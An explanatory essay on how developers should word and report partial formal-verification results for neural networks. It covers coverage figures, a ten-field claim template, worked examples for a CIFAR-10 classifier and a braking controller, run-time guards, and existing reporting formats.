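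The law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a developer could not defend a coverage figure merely by showing that the arithmetic was right. Suppose a company announces that its safeguards block 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, but it counted only requests in English, and the safeguards block 40% of requests in other languages. The figure is true for English requests, but whether it is misleading would depend on what the company disclosed about which requests it counted. Its materiality would depend on how much a reader relied on it. A company that had recorded its reasons for leaving out other languages would find it easier to show good faith.

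The prohibition is narrow and wouldn't apply to the car, the delivery robot or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one person at a time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian act and the EU's AI Act, likewise concerns only catastrophic and systemic risks. Most coverage figures describe smaller systems, for which readers have to rely on ordinary consumer and product law or ask their own questions.

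### Why report partial results anyway

Because a coverage figure can mislead in all these ways, a cautious developer might publish nothing until a proof is complete, which for a neural network of any substantial size usually means never publishing. Readers would then have only a general assurance of safety, which is less informative than a coverage figure of 57% and harder to question.

Selective reporting is worse. If developers publish coverage only when it exceeds 90%, readers can't tell whether an unreported system stands at 85% or at 5%. The customers who received the Nimrod safety case were in that position. They would have known that the work was unfinished if there had been a routine duty to report open hazards, however many there were.

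An incomplete result can also help the next person who works on the system, just as the first tool's partial result helped the second tool in Beyer and colleagues' paired program analyses. The same reasoning applies to whole safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* says that some of its claims could turn out to be false, but predicts that even imperfect cases will make reasoning about deployment more rigorous by making the argument explicit.

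The best reason to publish a bounded claim is that others can refute it. If a developer says that a car's controller always brakes hard enough when the sensor reads more than 10 metres, one failure at a reading of 15 metres refutes the claim, and anyone with the car and a test track can look for one. If the developer says only that the controller is "95% verified", no single crash refutes the claim, because any crash could fall in the unverified 5%.

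## How should a partial verification claim be worded?

Even a claim that a test could refute, such as "the controller always brakes hard enough when the sensor reads more than 10 metres", leaves out which version of the controller the engineers verified, how often the car is closer than 10 metres, and how the controller performed in tests at those distances. A full claim gives such details in a fixed list of fields, so that omissions are easy to notice.

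### Ten fields

None of the reporting formats discussed later in this section requires all the information a reader needs. The template in the table combines practices from several kinds of engineering, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Field | Why a reader needs it | Practice it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Property, in words and as a formula | "Verified" may mean that the car stops in time or only that its output is steady | Preconditions and postconditions in formal verification |
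| Component, weights and arithmetic | A proof covers one set of weights, run in one way | Number types in VNN-LIB 2.0; fixed software versions in the neural-network verification competition |
| Reference set and assumptions | A percentage means nothing without its denominator | Verification plans for chips; operating conditions in aviation |
| How size was measured | 95% of the metres can be 5% of the degrees | Research on quantitative verification |
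| Shares proved, refuted and undecided | A known failure is worse news than a timeout | Results of the neural-network verification competition |
| Stopping rule and exclusions | More time or a waiver can change the percentage | Time limits in competitions; waivers in chip sign-off |
| Evidence that the passes are not vacuous | A useless system may pass too | Vacuity checks for chips |
| Verifier, version and independent check | Verifiers have bugs | Witness validation in software verification |
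| Tests in the remainder | Without them, every undecided input has to count as a failure | Reliability testing; conditional model checking |
| What voids the claim | Systems and their surroundings change after the proof | Recorded doubts in safety cases |

A claim can state which arithmetic the proof covers, for example "proved for real numbers; rounding not analysed". Engineers can copy this convention from VNN-LIB, the language in which they write properties for neural-network verifiers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that requires a number type, such as 32-bit floating point, for every input and output. Engineers who will accept a proof about real numbers have to write the type "real", and so acknowledge that rounding may make the result unsound.

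Software versions belong in the same field. Ladner and colleagues state that the organisers of the 2026 competition checked counterexamples with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12 (ONNX is a standard file format for neural networks). Listing the versions lets others repeat the check with the same software.

The component named in the claim also has to be the one in the product. The first version of VNN-LIB could describe only one network with one input and one output, so engineers who wanted to verify several networks together merged them into one file. Roy and colleagues point out that the engineers then verified a file they did not deploy.

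The stopping rule affects how a reader should interpret the undecided share. If the verifier stopped because it reached a target of 90%, as PREMAP did, the other 10% may be easy to prove. If it timed out after 1,000 seconds on each open question, the rest is probably hard. A team that stops early may also report inputs as undecided when another hour of verification would have shown that they fail.

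Evidence against vacuity can be a single sentence that names a useless system that would also pass verification, such as a car that always brakes at full force.

A claim normally no longer applies once the weights change, but a second proof can sometimes extend it to the new weights. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets one query refer to two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after compression. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 0.5, and the old network's output provably stays below 0.4 throughout the certified region. If a verifier proves that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.05 in that region, the new output stays below 0.45 and the property still holds.

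### "66% certified robust"

The example below shows how a developer might describe the first CIFAR-10 classifier in Ladner and colleagues' results. It uses their counts and assumes that nobody has checked the proofs independently or run further tests.

> For 6,604 of the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set (66.04%), the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the correct label and keeps it under every change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. The classifier fails on another 2,738 (27.38%), mislabelling 1,646 of them unaltered and the other 1,092 after a permitted change. The remaining 658 (6.58%) are undecided because the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph, and we have not tested them further. We excluded no photographs. A classifier that gave every photograph the same label would score 10%. The proofs apply to real-number arithmetic, and no second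 program has checked them. An annexe gives the hash of the weights file, the number format and the version of the verifier. The claim lapses if anyone changes the weights or the number format, or finds a relevant bug in the verifier.

About four fifths of the uncertified 34% is known to fail, but someone who read only "66% certified" might suppose that all of it simply lacks a proof. The full version also gives the counts needed to work out the upper limit of 72.62%. The claim covers only these photographs, so a new one would need its own run. It supports no conclusion about blurred, rotated or much darker pictures, because those changes exceed 2/255.

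### "95% verified"

The braking controller is hypothetical, so its engineers can have done everything the template asks for:

> For every sensor reading above 10 metres and up to 200 metres, the braking network commands at least the force our stopping requirement sets for that reading. The reference set is every reading from 0 to 200 metres. The proof covers 95% of this range by length and an estimated 70% of driving time, based on 10,000 independent moments of recorded driving. Readings of 10 metres or less are undecided. The verifier found no counterexample among them and stopped after 24 hours. We waived no part of the reference set. The proof applies to the weights, software and processor listed in the annexe and accounts for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. A separate program checked the proof. The requirement sets no upper limit on braking, so a network that always braked at full force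 would also pass. The proof does not allow for sensor error, which can reach 3 metres. The network passed all 3,000 tests drawn from real use at readings of 5 to 10 metres and all 300 below 5 metres. The claim lapses if the weights, software, processor or sensor change, or if the car spends more than a third of its time at 10 metres or less.

The proof alone shows that the network brakes too gently for its reading in at most about 30% of driving time. The tests lower this bound to about 0.12%, provided that future driving resembles the recordings. Neither shows that the car will stop in time when the real gap is 12 metres, because the sensor may report 15. To show that, the engineers would have to prove that the network brakes hard enough for a gap 3 metres shorter than the reading.

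### Letting the network act only where it has a proof

The strongest use of a partial proof is in a run-time guard, which checks each input and lets the network act only if the input lies in the certified region. Otherwise, the guard hands control to a fallback, such as a simpler controller. The network's behavior outside the certified region then doesn't matter, because its output is never used there.

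Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe how to find regions that could serve this purpose. Their guidance comes from SAFESCAD, a University of York project on cars that share control with a driver. One of its examples is a network that predicts whether a driver's reactions will be slow, medium or fast. With a guard added, the method has four steps:

1. Group the recorded examples into clusters until each cluster contains only one label.
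2. From the centre of each cluster, have a verifier find a radius within which the network's answer provably never changes.
3. Store the centre, the radius and the label.
4. When a new input arrives, measure its distance to the stored centres. If it lies within the radius of one of them, use the network's answer. Otherwise, use the fallback.

Grese and Pasareanu expect these regions to be larger than neighbourhoods around single examples, because each comes from many examples with the same label. They suggest giving the regions to a safety controller in a searchable form, as a measure of confidence in the network's answers. Their proofs show that the network's answer is constant within a region, but whether that answer is correct depends on the labels in the data.

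With a guard, the system's failure rate is at most

P(handover) × P(fallback fails | handover) + P(guard wrongly lets the network act).

Suppose the braking controller hands over to the fallback for 30% of driving time, the fallback fails in one ten-thousandth of that time, and the guard makes a mistake in one millionth of all driving time. The bound is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000031, about 39 times lower than the 0.0012 that the engineers could support by testing the network. Each of the three inputs needs its own evidence.

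To show that the guard recognises the region, engineers must check that it tests the same numbers the network receives. If the guard reads the sensor a tenth of a second earlier, and the car is approaching a queue at 20 metres per second, the gap has shrunk by 2 metres by the time the network acts. Rounding can also put an input on the wrong side of the boundary, so the guard should use a slightly smaller region than the verifier certified. But no guard of this kind can detect a wrong reading that looks normal, such as 12 metres when the real gap is 9.

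The region must also be proved safe, because a guard built from ε-ProVe's boxes, which are only statistically safe, would let through any unsafe inputs they contain.

The fallback has to work safely in every situation where it can take over. If the network has braked properly on the way to a queue, the car might be closing at only 4 metres per second when the gap reaches 10 metres. A fallback that needs half a second to take over uses 2 metres, and braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 4²/(2 × 8) = 1 metre, so the car stops with 7 metres to spare. But if another vehicle cuts in 9 metres ahead while the car is closing at 20 metres per second, the same fallback needs 10 metres to take over and another 25 to stop. The engineers therefore have to show that such cases are rare enough to accept, or make the car avoid them in some other way.

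Whether the design is practical depends on how often the fallback is needed. A braking fallback that is in control for 30% of driving time is in effect a second main controller, and needs as much scrutiny as the first. If the fallback is the driver, they will have to take over in every queue. For images, the fallback can be needed much more often. A guard based on the certified neighbourhoods of handwritten training digits would have handed over to the fallback for every test digit. Frequent switching can also be a problem. If the gap hovers around 10 metres, control could pass back and forth several times a second, unless the guard keeps the fallback in control until the gap reaches, say, 12 metres.

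The system can also verify inputs as they arrive instead of looking them up on a stored map. The University of York's *Combined verification* describes DeepDECS, a method that rates the trustworthiness of each of a network's predictions during operation. The controller then acts confidently on trustworthy predictions and conservatively on the others. This works only if each check is quick. Murray's certifier might be fast enough for a car, but a verifier that may need 1,000 seconds is not.

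### What existing formats leave out

Software verification has the best-developed format for independent checks. In the yearly competition SV-COMP, a tool that reports a program as correct usually has to supply a witness, a file with information such as statements that hold on every pass through a loop. A separate program, the validator, uses the file to try to confirm the answer. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that the organisers cut the time limit for validating these witnesses from 15 minutes to 5 to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem is to solve.

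But the competition does not yet support correctness witnesses for its categories of programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or dynamically allocated memory. A neural network written in C consists mostly of arrays of floating-point numbers, so this check is missing where AI developers would need it. In those categories, the scoring is the main deterrent to false proofs. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so a tool that always guessed "correct" would have to be right 94% of the time to break even.

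SV-COMP witnesses also accompany only finished answers. A tool that runs out of time has nowhere to record what it proved, even though a method for doing so, conditional model checking, has existed since 2011. The SAT Competition's *Output Format*, for programs that solve logical formulas, has the same gap. On some tracks, a solver that finds a formula has no solution must write out a proof, but an unfinished run produces only "unknown".

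VNN-LIB 2.0 is a format for verification queries. A query contains the version of the language, the networks' inputs and outputs, and the constraints on them. The verifier returns a counterexample or reports that none exists. Roy and colleagues left out references to specific network files so that engineers can reuse a query after exporting the network again. Whoever reports the result therefore has to add which weights the verifier analysed, the time limit, and the shares proved and undecided. A standard format for proof certificates has only been proposed so far. The language has still spread quickly, and Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version.

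Aviation regulators have paid more attention to the reference set. In its guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. EASA asks for test data that cover this whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) object that the guidance does not settle how an applicant can show that the level is high enough.

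EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with Collins Aerospace, concluded in 2023 that formal methods can help assess whether a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The partners tried this on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. They recommended no particular method or tool and said that scalability needed more work. To check coverage, they divided the operating conditions into groups and looked at whether each contained enough examples. Stefani and colleagues criticise this check for not specifying how fine the groups should be and for judging the result by eye.

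One method divides each parameter into bins. Engineers remove the combinations of bins that are provably impossible or not critical to safety, then require at least one test in every remaining combination. For VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, the removal step cut the number of combinations by about 60%. Unlike the other formats, this method also lists the untested combinations.

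Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a test in every bin does not guarantee correct behaviour. If engineers divided the toy network's range into 100 equal bins, the 101 evenly spaced tests would reach every bin and still miss the defect. A report should therefore list tested bins separately from those a verifier has proved.

Proving whole bins is possible when there are few inputs, but harder for larger problems. Clavière, of Collins Aerospace, describes a method that repeatedly divides a small, bounded input space and uses formal verification to evaluate how well a network generalises to unseen data. Cofer (2023) presented results for a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Cofer's slide still lists "Coverage of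 input space?" as a question.

| Format | What it includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP witness | Program, property, information for an independent check | Unfinished proofs, frequency of inputs in use |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 query | Property, limits on inputs, number type | Weights, time limit, shares proved and undecided, independent check |
| Neural-network competition results | Counts proved and refuted, time limits, software versions | Frequency of inputs in use, vacuity checks, proofs that others can check |
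| EASA's guidance, as Stefani and colleagues describe it | Operating conditions, demand for complete coverage by test data | The level of completeness required and how to demonstrate it |

The guidance may soon become more specific. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

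### Do decision-makers need one number?

Someone who has to approve 40 components in a week may reasonably want a single figure for each rather than ten fields. That figure should usually be a bound on the failure rate, because a decision-maker can compare it with a limit on acceptable risk. They cannot do that with coverage, which is a share of the sensor's range. For the braking controller, the figure would be "too little braking for at most 0.12% of driving time", with the full claim attached for whoever has to check it.

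If a decision-maker insists on a coverage figure, replacing "95% verified" with one short sentence can still prevent the worst misunderstanding: "Proved at readings above 10 metres, with no proof for 30% of driving time."

A single coverage figure can be enough to compare two networks if the property, the reference set, the verifier and the time limit are the same. Even then, the undecided share may leave it unclear which network ranks higher, as it did for the standard and wide CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255.

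### Does listing the remainder help attackers?

Disclosing which inputs are certified does help attackers. The toy network fails on 0.2% of its range, so an attacker who tries random inputs needs about 500 attempts on average to find a failure. If the developer reveals that every slice except 0.4 to 0.5 is certified, the attacker needs about 50. If the developer publishes the counterexample 0.424, the attacker needs one. In general, ruling out 95% of the inputs makes a random search 20 times faster.

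Publishing only the certified region also reveals the uncertified remainder, which is everything outside it. Keeping both secret would prevent outsiders from refuting the claim, and would give little protection if the weights are public, since attackers could run a verifier themselves.

A developer can withhold counterexamples without hiding how much of the system is unproved. The public claim can give the certified region and the share of inputs known to fail, while the developer gives the exact failures to an independent assessor and fixes them or adds a guard. If the description of the certified region is also too dangerous to publish, as it might be for a fraud detector that criminals probe every day, the assessor can hold that too. The public claim should then give the size of the withheld part and name the assessor, so that readers know the information was compiled and withheld.
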